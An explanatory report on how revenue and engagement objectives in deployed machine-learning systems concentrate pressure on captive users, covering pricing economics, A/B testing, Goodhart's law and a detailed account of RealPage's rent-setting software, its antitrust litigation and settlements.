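# How revenue and engagement objectives shape deployed machine-learning systems

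## How a revenue or engagement objective works, and whom it presses hardest

Companies use machine learning to set rents and taxi fares, order the posts in a feed, decide which gamblers get bonus offers and tune chatbots' replies. In machine learning, a computer fits a program's rules to data or finds them by trial and error, instead of a programmer writing them. Somebody still has to choose the system's objective, which is the quantity the computer should increase. In commercial products, the objective is usually money (revenue per flat, profit per order) or use (minutes watched, messages sent).

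A revenue or engagement objective can put the most pressure on people who find it hard to leave, such as tenants, drivers, addicted gamblers, children and lonely users, even if no one at the company intended it. Most of the reasons involve only simple arithmetic.

### Objectives, proxies and pressure

Sometimes the objective is exactly what the company wants, as when a landlord uses a pricing program to raise revenue. In other products the objective is a proxy, a stand-in for something harder to measure, such as clicks in place of satisfaction. The most common proxy online is engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as clicks, comments, watch time or messages sent. Another is retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, which takes longer to measure. Companies can also ask users what they want (their stated preference), but answers cost more to collect than clicks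 and may contradict them.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, observed that most recommender systems (software that selects and orders the items a user sees) rely on predictions of engagement, such as whether a user will click. They warned that these signals may differ greatly from any notion of value worth optimising for.

A video site that wants satisfied viewers but trains its software on watch time may itself lose from the mismatch. A landlord who wants revenue and uses software that maximizes it has no such mismatch, but the objective leaves out the tenant's welfare. Arguments about "misaligned" commercial systems often treat these two situations as the same, though a better measurement would help only in the first.

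The effect of a revenue or engagement objective depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly and how often a system is pushed towards a higher score. An editor who glances at watch time once a month applies little pressure, while a company that retrains its software every night on new clicks applies a great deal. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that failures of measurement matter more as a proxy is optimised more powerfully, and are therefore especially critical in AI.

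### Four places where an objective acts

A revenue or engagement objective enters a system most obviously through model training. Engineers write the objective into the formula that training optimizes, so the model learns, for example, to predict clicks. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that increase a number called the reward signal, which represents the objective.

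A trained model may only produce forecasts. A second piece of software, the live optimiser, turns them into a price or a ranking, repeatedly through the day. A forecast of how many tenants would sign at each rent starts to affect people when the optimiser uses it to pick the rent with the highest forecast revenue.

A/B tests give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare the results. If a company ships only the buttons, layouts and reminders that raise the number of visits, then after a few hundred tests the product as a whole encourages visits, even though no single feature has an objective of its own. Many companies add a guardrail metric, a second measure, such as the number of people who switch off notifications, that must not worsen if a change is to ship.

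Managers' targets are the last place a revenue or engagement objective enters, and the easiest to overlook. A target for daily users influences which ideas engineers test and how seriously people take a bad guardrail result, so it can shape a product without appearing in any model. A company can therefore truthfully say that it does not train its model on engagement, even though its tests and bonuses select for engagement.

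### The pricing rule

Standard economics gives an exact account of who pays under a revenue or profit objective. The account starts from price elasticity, the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by one per cent. With an elasticity of 2, a one per cent price rise reduces sales by two per cent.

Let p be the price, c the cost of supplying one unit, q the number of units sold and e the elasticity. Profit is (p − c) × q. Now raise the price by one per cent. The seller gains 0.01 × p on each of the roughly q units it still sells. It also loses 0.01 × e × q sales, each of which used to bring in p − c. As long as the gain exceeds the loss, the seller should go on raising the price, and at the best price the two are equal:

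0.01 × p × q = 0.01 × e × q × (p − c)

Cancelling and rearranging gives

(p − c) / p = 1 / e

The left side is the markup, the share of the price left after covering cost. Economists call the result the Lerner rule, after Abba Lerner, who formalised this measure of market power in 1934. The markup is a fifth of the price at an elasticity of 5 and two thirds at 1.5. If elasticity is below 1, the price is too low to maximise profit, because raising it would increase revenue and leave fewer units to supply.

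Elasticity is low for captive users, people with few or no acceptable alternatives to a product, employer or landlord. A seller who can identify captive users can apply the rule separately to them and to everyone else. This is personalised pricing, which means using personal data to set a price for a person or group. US laws often call it surveillance pricing.

Suppose that at price p, captive users buy 100 − p units, mobile users buy 100 − 2p, and each unit costs 20 to supply. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, total sales are 200 − 3p and profit is (p − 20)(200 − 3p), which peaks at a price of about 43.3. If the seller can charge each group a different price, it maximises (p − 20)(100 − p) for captive users and (p − 20)(100 − 2p) for mobile users, and the best prices are 60 and 35. The table also gives each group's consumer surplus, the difference between the most its members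 would have paid and what they pay.

| | One common price | Separate prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price to captive users | 43.3 | 60 |
| Price to mobile users | 43.3 | 35 |
| Units captive users buy | 56.7 | 40 |
| Units mobile users buy | 13.3 | 30 |
| Seller's profit | 1,633 | 2,050 |
| Captive users' surplus | 1,606 | 800 |
| Mobile users' surplus | 44 | 225 |

Both prices fit the rule. At a price of 60, the captive group's elasticity is 1.5 and the markup is 40/60, or two thirds. At 35, the mobile group's elasticity is about 2.3 and the markup is 15/35. Total sales are 70 units whether the seller charges one price or two, but charging two leaves users 625 worse off in total and the seller only 417 better off. The difference of 208 is lost because separate prices shift units from captive users who valued them highly to mobile users who valued them less.

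Income plays no part in this example. The captive group pays more because fewer of its members stop buying when the price goes up. A poor shopper with three supermarkets on the bus route is mobile, while a well-paid patient with only one clinic within reach is captive. The pressure therefore falls on people who lack alternatives rather than on the poor as such, although the two groups often overlap because moving house or changing jobs takes savings. Elasticity can also be low because a passenger is too rich to look at the fare. The pricing rule treats that passenger the same as a tenant who can't move, though the markup may put the tenant in arrears and is only a nuisance to the passenger.

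Separate prices also raise mobile users' surplus fivefold. Banning separate prices would remove that gain, while limiting the gap between the two prices would shrink both the gain and the harm.

### Two markets where economists tried it

Evidence from actual customers supports both lessons. Nicholas Buchholz and four other economists studied 1.9 million ride requests made from 2016 to 2018 on Liftago, a Prague taxi platform where drivers bid for each passenger (*Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, Microeconomic Insights). Because the same riders appear many times, the economists could estimate how much each one minds a higher price and a longer wait. In their simulations, personalising prices on both sensitivities raised the platform's profit by about 8 per cent and cut total consumer surplus by 2 to 3 per cent, compared with a single profit-maximising price per trip. About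 62.5 per cent of riders were better off. Surplus nearly tripled for the riders most sensitive to price and waiting, and roughly halved for the least sensitive.

The same simulations showed a much larger loss before any personal data was used. When the platform stopped the auction and set one price itself, its profit nearly tripled, consumer surplus fell by about a third and drivers' profits fell by about 75 per cent. The figure for drivers assumes that they do not leave, which the economists think is reasonable in the short run for a small platform but less so for a big one. They conclude that market power does more damage than personal data.

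Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested prices on real buyers at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site whose customers in the study were businesses. They first quoted randomly chosen monthly prices to new customers and used the results to model demand from each firm's observable features. They then tested the resulting prices on a new sample. The best single price was $327, which was predicted to earn 55 per cent more profit than the $99 the company had been charging. Personalised prices were predicted to add another 19 per cent. Compared with the best single price, they reduced total customer surplus, by 23 per cent according to the working-paper version, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2021), but more than 60 per cent of customers gained. The customers who paid more tended to be larger firms, with around 20 employees rather than 10.

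In that market, the pressure fell harder on the stronger party. I would not assume the same of housing. A taxi passenger in Prague can choose another way home and a business can advertise a vacancy elsewhere, so low elasticity in both studies probably reflects wealth or indifference. Where the good is a necessity and switching is expensive, low elasticity may instead identify people who can't easily go elsewhere. Dubé and Misra also found several cases in which restricting what the seller could know about its customers lowered their surplus further, so less data is not always the answer.

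### An average that rises while most people use less

Engagement objectives produce a similar concentration even though no price is involved. Suppose a service with 1,000 users changes its feed, and the change adds 60 minutes a day for 20 of them but reduces use by one minute a day for each of the other 980. Total use rises by 220 minutes a day, because the gain is 1,200 minutes and the loss is 980. The company's A/B test measures the average treatment effect, which is the mean daily use among users who received the change minus the mean among those who did not. Here it is 0.22 minutes per user. A real service would need far more than 1,000 users to distinguish such a small difference from noise, but large platforms have them. The change passes the test, although 98 per cent of users now use the product slightly less.

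The minutes don't show whether the extra hour is good for the 20, who may have found a hobby or may be unable to stop.

*Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020), by four LinkedIn researchers, points out that most experimentation platforms primarily report averages. In its example, a website has ten users who each visit once a day. A change that doubles total visits could double every user's visits, or it could more than quadruple a few users' visits and reduce everyone else's, and the standard report would look the same. The researchers analysed thousands of LinkedIn's experiments and found that changes with no average effect often did affect some users, frequently without the responsible teams intending it. In one case, a promotion for a feature did no average harm elsewhere on the site but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled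 it.

Their remedy uses the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare income distributions. The index is zero when everyone has the same amount and rises with inequality. How fast it rises depends on an aversion parameter, which reflects how much the person calculating it dislikes inequality. In the example above, suppose all 1,000 users began at 30 minutes a day and the parameter is 0.5. The change moves the index from 0 to about 0.011. A manager with that degree of aversion would give up 1.1 per cent of all minutes to avoid the new spread, and since the change adds only 0.7 per cent, the manager should reject it. With a parameter of 0.2, the manager should accept it.

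The LinkedIn results also show that raising engagement does not always mean drawing more use from the heaviest users. Notifications for new members raised average engagement and made it more equal, because they reached people who were about to stop using the site. Improvements to the version of the app for slow connections had the same effect. But the index measures only inequality of use, so it would not distinguish a lonely teenager from a contented enthusiast if both spent four hours a day on the site.

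### A feature that predicts response is enough

A system that estimates how much each user will respond can concentrate on vulnerable people without containing any concept of vulnerability. *Decoding ML Decision* (2026), a paper on large-scale ranking, defines the heterogeneous treatment effect as the difference between the same user's outcomes under a new version and the old one, and notes that online marketers have widely adopted estimates of it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person at one time, so analysts estimate the difference from features such as hour of the day, account age, past spending, and response to earlier offers.

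LinkedIn's work on notifications is a mild example. In *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019), the researchers sorted members into cohorts by their estimated response and gave each cohort its own cap on notifications. In live tests, the personalised caps raised visits while keeping the guardrail metrics within acceptable bounds. They also did better than caps based on a common-sense grouping of members by how often they visited.

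The same process could offer free bets instead of notifications and aim for deposits instead of visits. A feature such as "deposits again within ten minutes of losing" would probably predict response very well, but it would also pick out many people with a gambling problem. The software would do this without a column for addiction, and deleting a diagnosis from the data would change little if the late-night deposits remained. As the process repeats, the objective comes to depend on the most responsive users, because the total rises fastest where behaviour changes most. Researchers have also produced this pattern in a simulated chatbot.

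The same gap in knowledge makes harm hard to catch. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023) is about stopping experiments early when they harm participants. A treatment can harm one group while helping or not affecting others, and the experimenter sees each participant's features and outcome but not their group. The average effect across all participants can then look safe even though one group is being harmed. The experimenter therefore needs the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect within one group, and estimating it means first using the features to identify the group. A sales team has a stronger commercial reason to do this for deposits than anyone has to do it for distress.

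### What the objective leaves out

The objective also affects things it leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, all competing for limited resources, and gives a machine an objective that includes only some of those attributes.

One example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, but attention is finite, so their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality of engagement and diversity of content take effort and money to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and quality of engagement in the objective.

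Suppose the feed's attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below zero. Overall value is 16. As the machine shifts towards revenue and engagement, it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where overall value is 20, the best possible. A company that checked at this point would see a success. But the objective is still rising, so the machine continues until it reaches about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where overall value is about 14, lower than at the start.

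Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such optimisation converges, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed attention to increase revenue. That would raise the objective, so the optimisation would not yet have converged. They add that this outcome alone need not be bad. For losses to be unlimited, pushing the world far enough in any direction must also make it either impossible or undesirable, and some neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under those conditions, the result holds for any optimisation method and any choice of measured attributes that omits at least one.

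The model allows two ways to avoid the loss. The machine can hold constant the attributes that the objective omits, which is hard to arrange when nobody has listed them, or people can keep revising the objective faster than the machine changes the world. But the model assumes that the person who sets the objective also suffers the loss. A platform whose users bear the loss of well-being has much less reason to revise its objective until they leave, which captive users cannot do.

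*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) uses a deliberately simplified model to compare a policy that maximises engagement with one that also considers how much users benefit from the items. The second policy recovered most of the lost benefit to users with a minuscule drop in engagement, because a feed that shows several items at once can include some exploration. If real platforms resemble that model, they could avoid much of the harm while losing little engagement, and the harm probably persists in part because of what their managers measure.

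### Goodhart's law

The general name for trouble with proxies is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he claimed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens.

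Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, and nobody can avoid it. Any imperfect proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If quality and error vary equally and follow bell curves, videos that score ten points above average on the proxy will, on average, be only five points above average in quality, so selection still helps, but less than the scores suggest.

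In extremal Goodhart, selecting for a proxy leads to cases outside the range where the proxy tracked the goal. Among people who watch between ten minutes and an hour a day, more viewing may well go with more enjoyment, but this does not show that someone who watches for seven hours is happier than someone who watches for two. The engineers who checked the relationship probably had few seven-hour users in their data before the system began optimizing for viewing time and produced more of them.

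Causal Goodhart arises when acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example that building enough windmills where the wind is strong changes the wind. Adversarial Goodhart arises when other people respond to the proxy with their own aims. For example, when a feed ranks by clicks, publishers write headlines that attract clicks, and staff whose bonuses depend on daily users find ways to raise that number.

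In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the measure is very wrong rather than slightly wrong. Long tails favour the strong form. This makes engagement data look worrying, because a small number of compulsive users can combine enormous watch time with little or no satisfaction.

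### Influence on the users who supply the signal

Height is at least a stable proxy, because drafting tall players does not make anyone taller. Clicks and minutes are less stable, because the product affects the people who produce them. A recommender can score higher by finding things its users like, or by changing the users so that they click more. A streak counter that rewards daily visits is a familiar example. Before the counter existed, a visit was decent evidence of interest. Afterwards, some users visit only to keep their streak, and the company still records more visits. Manheim and Garrabrant's nearest category is metric manipulation, in which someone changes the measure directly without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades.

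A small error in the objective can be enough to make an agent settle for a step towards the goal instead of the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that slightly rewards an intermediate step as if it were a goal. In its example, reaching the real goal is worth M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward. The proxy values the intermediate step at only a twentieth of M, but staying there yields more per period, so the best policy under the proxy never leaves. A dating service has much the same structure, because a lasting match takes two customers off the app for years, while customers who keep browsing use it every evening.

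An ordinary A/B test will not distinguish better recommendations from a stronger habit, since both raise the score by increasing the minutes users spend. The users' changed behaviour then enters the next round of training data as evidence of what they like.

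## Rent-setting software: RealPage

Many American tenants are captive users under the pricing rule, because moving costs money and they need a home. RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, sells landlords the country's most widely used revenue management software. The software recommends a new rent for each type of flat every day, with revenue as its objective.

Most public knowledge of how the software works comes from the federal government's lawsuit against RealPage, filed in August 2024 under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (Department of Justice, 2025), quotes internal documents and testimony at length. RealPage settled before trial, so no court has tested the government's account. The complaint covers three products: YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options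 (LRO), which RealPage bought in 2017. YieldStar and AIRM share much of their code. LRO relied mainly on information that landlords entered about their competitors.

### From signed leases to a daily rent

According to the complaint, RealPage trained AIRM on millions of signed leases, renewal applications and forms that visitors filled in. Training produced one set of numerical weights for supply and demand, which the software applied to every client in the country. RealPage repeated the training three or four times a year.

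Each night, the software forecast how many flats in a building would fall vacant and how many people would apply for them. It then compared actual leasing with the forecast for each floor plan (a group of similar flats) and recommended a new rent if leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast. It could also recommend a new rent when supply and demand were in balance, if nearby buildings' rents had moved. To set the size of the change, it estimated price elasticity, partly from competitors' private lease records, and calculated how far the rent could rise while the building still signed its target number of leases.

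A property manager reviewed the result by 9:30 each morning. The software then priced individual flats, adjusting for the view, how long the flat had been empty and when a new lease would end. If too many leases were due to end in twelve months, it added a premium to twelve-month leases so that the landlord would not have to fill many flats at once. The complaint alleges that this adjustment could only raise prices and that it applied even when the manager had rejected the recommended rent.

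Managers could accept many recommendations with one action, but had to justify each refusal in writing. A RealPage adviser read the justification and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. Landlords could also switch on auto-accept, which by default approved changes of up to 3 per cent a day and 8 per cent a week. An asking rent of $1,500 could therefore change by $120 in a week without anyone reviewing it. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn on auto-accept with limits of zero, so that they would then only have to discuss how far to raise the limits.

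RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price was within 1 per cent of it. By that count, landlords accepted 40 to 50 per cent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. More than 85 per cent of final prices were within 5 per cent of the recommendation. The second figure is weaker evidence of strong influence than the Department of Justice suggests, because rents seldom move by 5 per cent overnight. A manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often have charged within 5 per cent of the recommendation.

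### Features said to resist price cuts

The complaint also describes rules that overrode the software's ordinary calculation. RealPage called them guardrails, though they are unrelated to guardrail metrics. One rule prevented the software from recommending a rent below the smoothed minimum at competing buildings. The upper end of the market range was a soft ceiling that recommendations could exceed.

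Revenue protection mode switched on when the software predicted that a building could not reach its target occupancy. The software then lowered its target number of leases, rather than the rent, and maximised revenue from those leases. In June 2023 a landlord with many empty flats complained that "something in your model is broken". RealPage replied that the model still predicted more revenue from letting fewer flats at higher rents.

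Once a floor plan had reached its target, sold-out mode recommended the highest rent that any competitor charged, even if some flats were still empty. Before 2022, it recommended 95 per cent of the building's own recent peak rent. Another rule, the governor, recommended a new price if the software predicted that it would bring in more revenue than the day before. If the software predicted less, the governor recommended the recent average price instead, even when a cut would have been better for the landlord that day.

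The last of these is hard to explain as maximising one building's revenue, since it sometimes kept a rent that the software's own calculation had rejected. Revenue protection is easier to explain that way, because even a landlord with no competitors to worry about might choose it.

### Why a landlord may prefer empty flats

Suppose a building has 100 flats. Letting 98 of them at $1,500 a month brings in $147,000, while letting 95 at $1,560 brings in $148,200. The higher rent loses $4,500 from three more empty flats, but the remaining 95 tenants pay $5,700 more in total. A manager judged on revenue would therefore prefer the higher rent, while one judged on occupancy would prefer the lower. According to the complaint, landlords who used RealPage's advisory service agreed to make revenue growth, instead of occupancy, the official measure of the software's success, and to change their leasing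 agents' commissions accordingly.

The effect on revenue depends on how many tenants leave. If a 4 per cent rent increase loses about 3 per cent of tenants, the elasticity is roughly 0.8. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimated a median elasticity of 3.26 for an individual building. With that elasticity, the same increase would leave only about 85 flats let, and monthly revenue would fall to around $133,000. They estimated an elasticity of 1.30 for all the professionally managed buildings in their data taken together. If every building raised its rent by 4 per cent, each would keep about 93 flats let and lose only about $2,000 in monthly revenue, before counting what the landlord saves on running costs.

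A landlord acting alone therefore has good reason not to try the higher rent on new applicants, who can compare buildings, but landlords acting together have much less to lose by trying it. The example fits best when tenants are unlikely to leave, such as at lease renewal.

### Tenants at renewal

A sitting tenant has to compare the new rent with the rent on another flat plus the cost of moving. If moving would cost $2,400, that is $200 a month over a one-year lease. Someone who could rent an equivalent flat nearby for $1,500 would still save money by staying at any rent below $1,700. If the nearby landlord uses the same software and also raises the rent, to $1,560, that limit rises to $1,760, even though the cost of moving hasn't changed.

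Landlords also know more than tenants do. RealPage collected renewal rents, which nobody publishes, from its clients. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, describes two AIRM models that predict whether a tenant will renew. One predicts this before the landlord approves a renewal rent, and the other takes the approved rent into account.

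In some places, few independent landlords are left to undercut a high offer. According to the complaint, there are 595 postal districts, each with at least 1,000 flats in larger buildings, where five or fewer landlords manage more than half of those flats. The complaint also quotes the chat from a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, where representatives of fifteen landlords shared their plans for renewals and discounts within about fifteen minutes. One wrote that tenants were asking for a free month on renewal and "being denied, but still signing the renewal". The remark illustrates demand that responds little to price, but it also shows landlords coordinating by talking to one another, without needing an algorithm.

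### Two explanations for higher rents

In 2022 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that RealPage was helping landlords set rents in a way that legal experts said could lead to cartel-like behaviour. Dozens of tenants sued, and the Justice Department sued in 2024. According to the department's complaint, one landlord said that it had raised rents by more than 25 per cent within eleven months of adopting RealPage's YieldStar software and had brought its competitors' rents up too. Nobody can tell how much of that rise the software caused without a comparison with similar buildings that did not adopt it.

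Calder-Wang and Kim collected adoption dates for rent-setting software from archived surveys, press releases and social media, and matched them with yearly rents and occupancy for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million flats, of which about a third used the software. The economists wanted to separate two possible effects of the software: helping a landlord respond faster to demand, and setting rents that maximise the combined profit of everyone who uses it.

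In a recession, a landlord who responds quickly should cut rents sooner and fill more flats, while coordinated landlords should keep rents up. Between 2008 and 2010, adopters charged less than other buildings of similar quality in the same city and had higher occupancy. In the recovery, especially after 2013, they charged more and had more vacancies. The pattern in the recession is good evidence that adopters responded more quickly. It also fits poorly with the allegation that the software resists price cuts, though the data end before AIRM launched in 2020 and sold-out mode changed in 2022.

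The economists looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods within the same city. Where more buildings used the same program, adopters charged higher rents and had lower occupancy, whereas faster responses alone should move rent and occupancy in the same direction. Buildings using YieldStar did not react measurably to the share of neighbouring buildings using LRO, or vice versa. Unobserved differences in cost could still have produced the result, so they then modelled how renters in ten cities choose between homes.

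The model gives the markup that each theory implies, and subtracting that markup from the rent gives an estimate of the landlord's costs. If the theory is right, those costs should be unrelated to factors that affect only markups. For the period before RealPage bought LRO, the test favoured the theory that landlords using the same program maximised their joint profit over the theory that each maximised its own. It found no significant coordination between users of different programs. For the period after the purchase, the test against full coordination was not significant, possibly because RealPage kept running the two systems separately.

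Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the extra markup at $25 per flat per month in 2019. They give a total of about $1.5 billion a year across 4.2 million flats, although multiplying those figures gives about $1.3 billion. They did not see the algorithm, and they do not claim to have detected an agreement or to judge whether anyone broke the law. Of the households that left a building in their model, 79 per cent chose a rental outside the data, so even coordinated landlords faced competition.

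The evidence therefore supports both explanations. Faster response to demand is directly visible in rents and occupancy. The evidence for coordination is weaker because it depends on the neighbourhood pattern and on a model of demand that could be wrong. Pooled data can also change rents even if every landlord is still competing, because each knows more. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) sets out to address this complication.

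An article on PYMNTS, a business news site, draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol to explain why the estimate is only $25 despite the wide gap between the two elasticities. A nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive one, so its landlord competes weakly even without coordination. Coordination therefore does less harm, though tenants in a full market have few alternatives either way.

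### The White House estimate

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, published by the President's Council of Economic Advisers in December 2024, puts the cost higher, at about $70 a month for each affected flat, or $3.8 billion in 2023. It tries to separate the effect of coordination from any gain in efficiency, and estimates that nearly one in four flats in larger buildings were priced using a RealPage algorithm.

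The CEA (2024) estimate is not independent confirmation, because its appendix takes its elasticities from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study (4.79 for one building and 1.93 for the whole market). The CEA interpolated linearly between them by the share of flats using the software. If a quarter of flats use it, the elasticity is about 4.1. By the Lerner rule, the markup then rises from 21 to 25 per cent of the rent, which for a fixed cost means a rent increase of about 5 per cent, or $73 on a $1,500 flat. Using Calder-Wang and Kim's revised elasticities in the same calculation would raise the increase to more than 8 per cent. Because the result is so sensitive to its inputs, it is best read as a rough guide. The $25 estimate comes from a fuller model and deserves more weight.

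### What RealPage answers

RealPage denies that its software raised rents unlawfully. Stephen Weissman, its lawyer, argued in The Independent's *DOJ touts victory for renters as deal is reached over ‘secret algorithm’* that the private data were aggregated and anonymised, and that they include rents "typically lower than advertised rents". Software that used only advertised rents would overestimate what other landlords charge. RealPage also says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rent, and that landlords may follow, change or ignore a recommendation.

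The first point is reasonable, and the finding that adopters cut rents in the recession gives it some support. But the point does not explain why the software would need a floor based on competitors' rents, or a rule that filtered out some price cuts. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation without acting against RealPage or anyone else, according to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case Against RealPage* (2025). Wilson Sonsini is a law firm that represents a defendant in the tenants' litigation.

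### The federal settlement

RealPage and the Justice Department agreed on terms on 24 November 2025. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The judgment treats runtime, when the software produces a rent, separately from the training of the underlying models.

| Subject | What the judgment requires |
|---|---|
| Runtime data | RealPage may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data to produce a rent, with two exceptions |
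| Training data | Nonpublic data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases |
| Geography | The three existing AIRM models may not use a location variable narrower than a state. New models trained on sensitive nonpublic data may not go below the national level |
| Auto-accept and overrides | Each landlord must choose its own auto-accept settings, and RealPage may not obstruct a refusal |
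| Price limits | Limits on increases and decreases must be symmetrical, and each landlord must set its own |
| Surveys and meetings | RealPage must stop surveying landlords for private data and may not host discussions of pricing strategy |
| Supervision | A monitor serves for three years, which the Department may extend by up to 18 months |

One runtime exception applies to new buildings with less than two years of history whose owners have no comparable building elsewhere. For these, RealPage may use another owner's data from a different metropolitan area, but it may not use the same data for two competing owners in one area. The other exception allows limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024. The judgment treats any lease record at least 16 months old as inactive because, the Department of Justice notes, only about 7 per cent of leases run for longer than a year.

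A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026), a research and advocacy group, had earlier raised objections, asking how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules and why the software may still use some competitor data that owners enter themselves.

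Besides objecting to the exchange of data, the complaint argued that landlords who share one set of learned weights will react to events in the same way. Under the judgment, the state-level limit prevents a model from learning that tenants in one district put up with larger increases than tenants in the next, but RealPage can still train a single model on many landlords' old leases and run it for all of them.

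### Tenants' claims and the states

Tenants brought their own case in a federal court in Tennessee, where they face a harder legal test than in an ordinary price-fixing case. Under the per se rule, courts condemn plain price-fixing without asking whether it did harm. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains why the Tennessee court instead chose the rule of reason, which requires it to weigh the effects. The landlords had signed up at different times, had not communicated directly and had kept some control over their prices. The court also saw no means of enforcing the alleged agreement, and pricing by algorithm was new. In a law review note, McQuade (2025) argues that current antitrust law is inadequate for such schemes and that legislators should target their critical features.

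On 15 October 2026 the court gave final approval to settlements with 41 landlords and managers worth $359.9 million. All of them deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations. About $222 million remains after legal fees and expenses but before administration costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*. The plan divides the money using estimates, not court findings, that tenants were overcharged by 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the market. The claims cover seven years, but the $359.9 million is about a quarter of the extra markup that Calder-Wang and Kim calculate for one year. Their total includes some landlords who are not part of the settlements. The tenants' claims against RealPage itself continue.

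None of the ten states that had joined the federal lawsuit was part of the federal settlement with RealPage. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reported that North Carolina's attorney general confirmed the state's case was still active after the judge approved the settlement. Greystar, the largest US landlord, had earlier agreed to pay $7 million to a group of states. The federal case against the landlords has also been shrinking. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, another large property manager.

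### Bans and the First Amendment

San Francisco, Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Seattle are among the cities that have acted against rent-setting algorithms. In October 2025 the governors of New York and California signed laws on pricing algorithms. New York's law covers housing, while California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. AB 325 defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. It forbids using or distributing such an algorithm only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits harder to dismiss at an early stage, because plaintiffs need not plead facts that tend to rule out independent action.

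RealPage sued the city of Berkeley in April 2025 and New York's attorney general that November to challenge the city and state bans, arguing that rent recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment. It says New York's law forbids even advice based on public information. Supporters of the bans can reply that price-fixing agreements also consist of words and have never had that protection. This reply is stronger for AB 325, which applies only where there is an agreement or coercion, than for a law that forbids the recommendation itself.

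### The same objective with less data

The federal judgment does not restrict the revenue objective. In the example of the 100 flats, the software can still recommend $1,560 if it predicts from permitted data that 95 tenants would pay it. But the judgment should make that prediction less likely to come true, because a neighbouring landlord that no longer receives recommendations based on this building's private rents has more reason to keep its own rent at $1,500 and take the tenants who leave. How much rents fall depends on how much of the earlier increase came from coordination. Based on Calder-Wang and Kim's average, they would fall by about $25 a month.

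The new limits on data will affect small landlords more than large ones, because an owner with thousands of flats can estimate elasticity from its own records, while a small owner has too little data. Old data may also keep much of their value for estimating elasticity, since tenants' willingness to move probably changes more slowly than market rents do. Separately run pricing agents may also learn to keep prices high without sharing any data, and a ban on pooling would not prevent this.

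Tenants renewing their leases have the least to gain. The two models that predict whether a tenant will renew remain in use, subject to the limits on training data, and a landlord can still raise the rent as far as the predicted loss of tenants allows. More competition would improve the alternatives nearby, but the tenant would still have to pay the $2,400 to move. Antitrust law does little to restrict a landlord who exploits that cost alone. The newer laws on personalised pricing might apply if the landlord used personal data to set a different rent for each tenant.

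## Prices and pay set person by person: Instacart and Uber

RealPage's software priced flats regardless of who came to see them. Grocery and taxi apps can set a different price for each customer, because customers are logged in, the company has a record of their past behaviour, and changing a price on a screen costs almost nothing. Some of these apps also set workers' pay, so the company can look for both the most a customer will pay and the least a worker will accept.

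### Market conditions or the buyer

Dynamic pricing follows market conditions. When a concert ends and everyone wants a taxi, the fare rises for all of them. Personalised pricing depends on who the buyer is, so two people leaving the same concert for the same suburb could see different fares. A guide for company lawyers on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, says a company's legal risk depends on which kind of pricing it uses, since nearly every new American law and inquiry targets personalised pricing.

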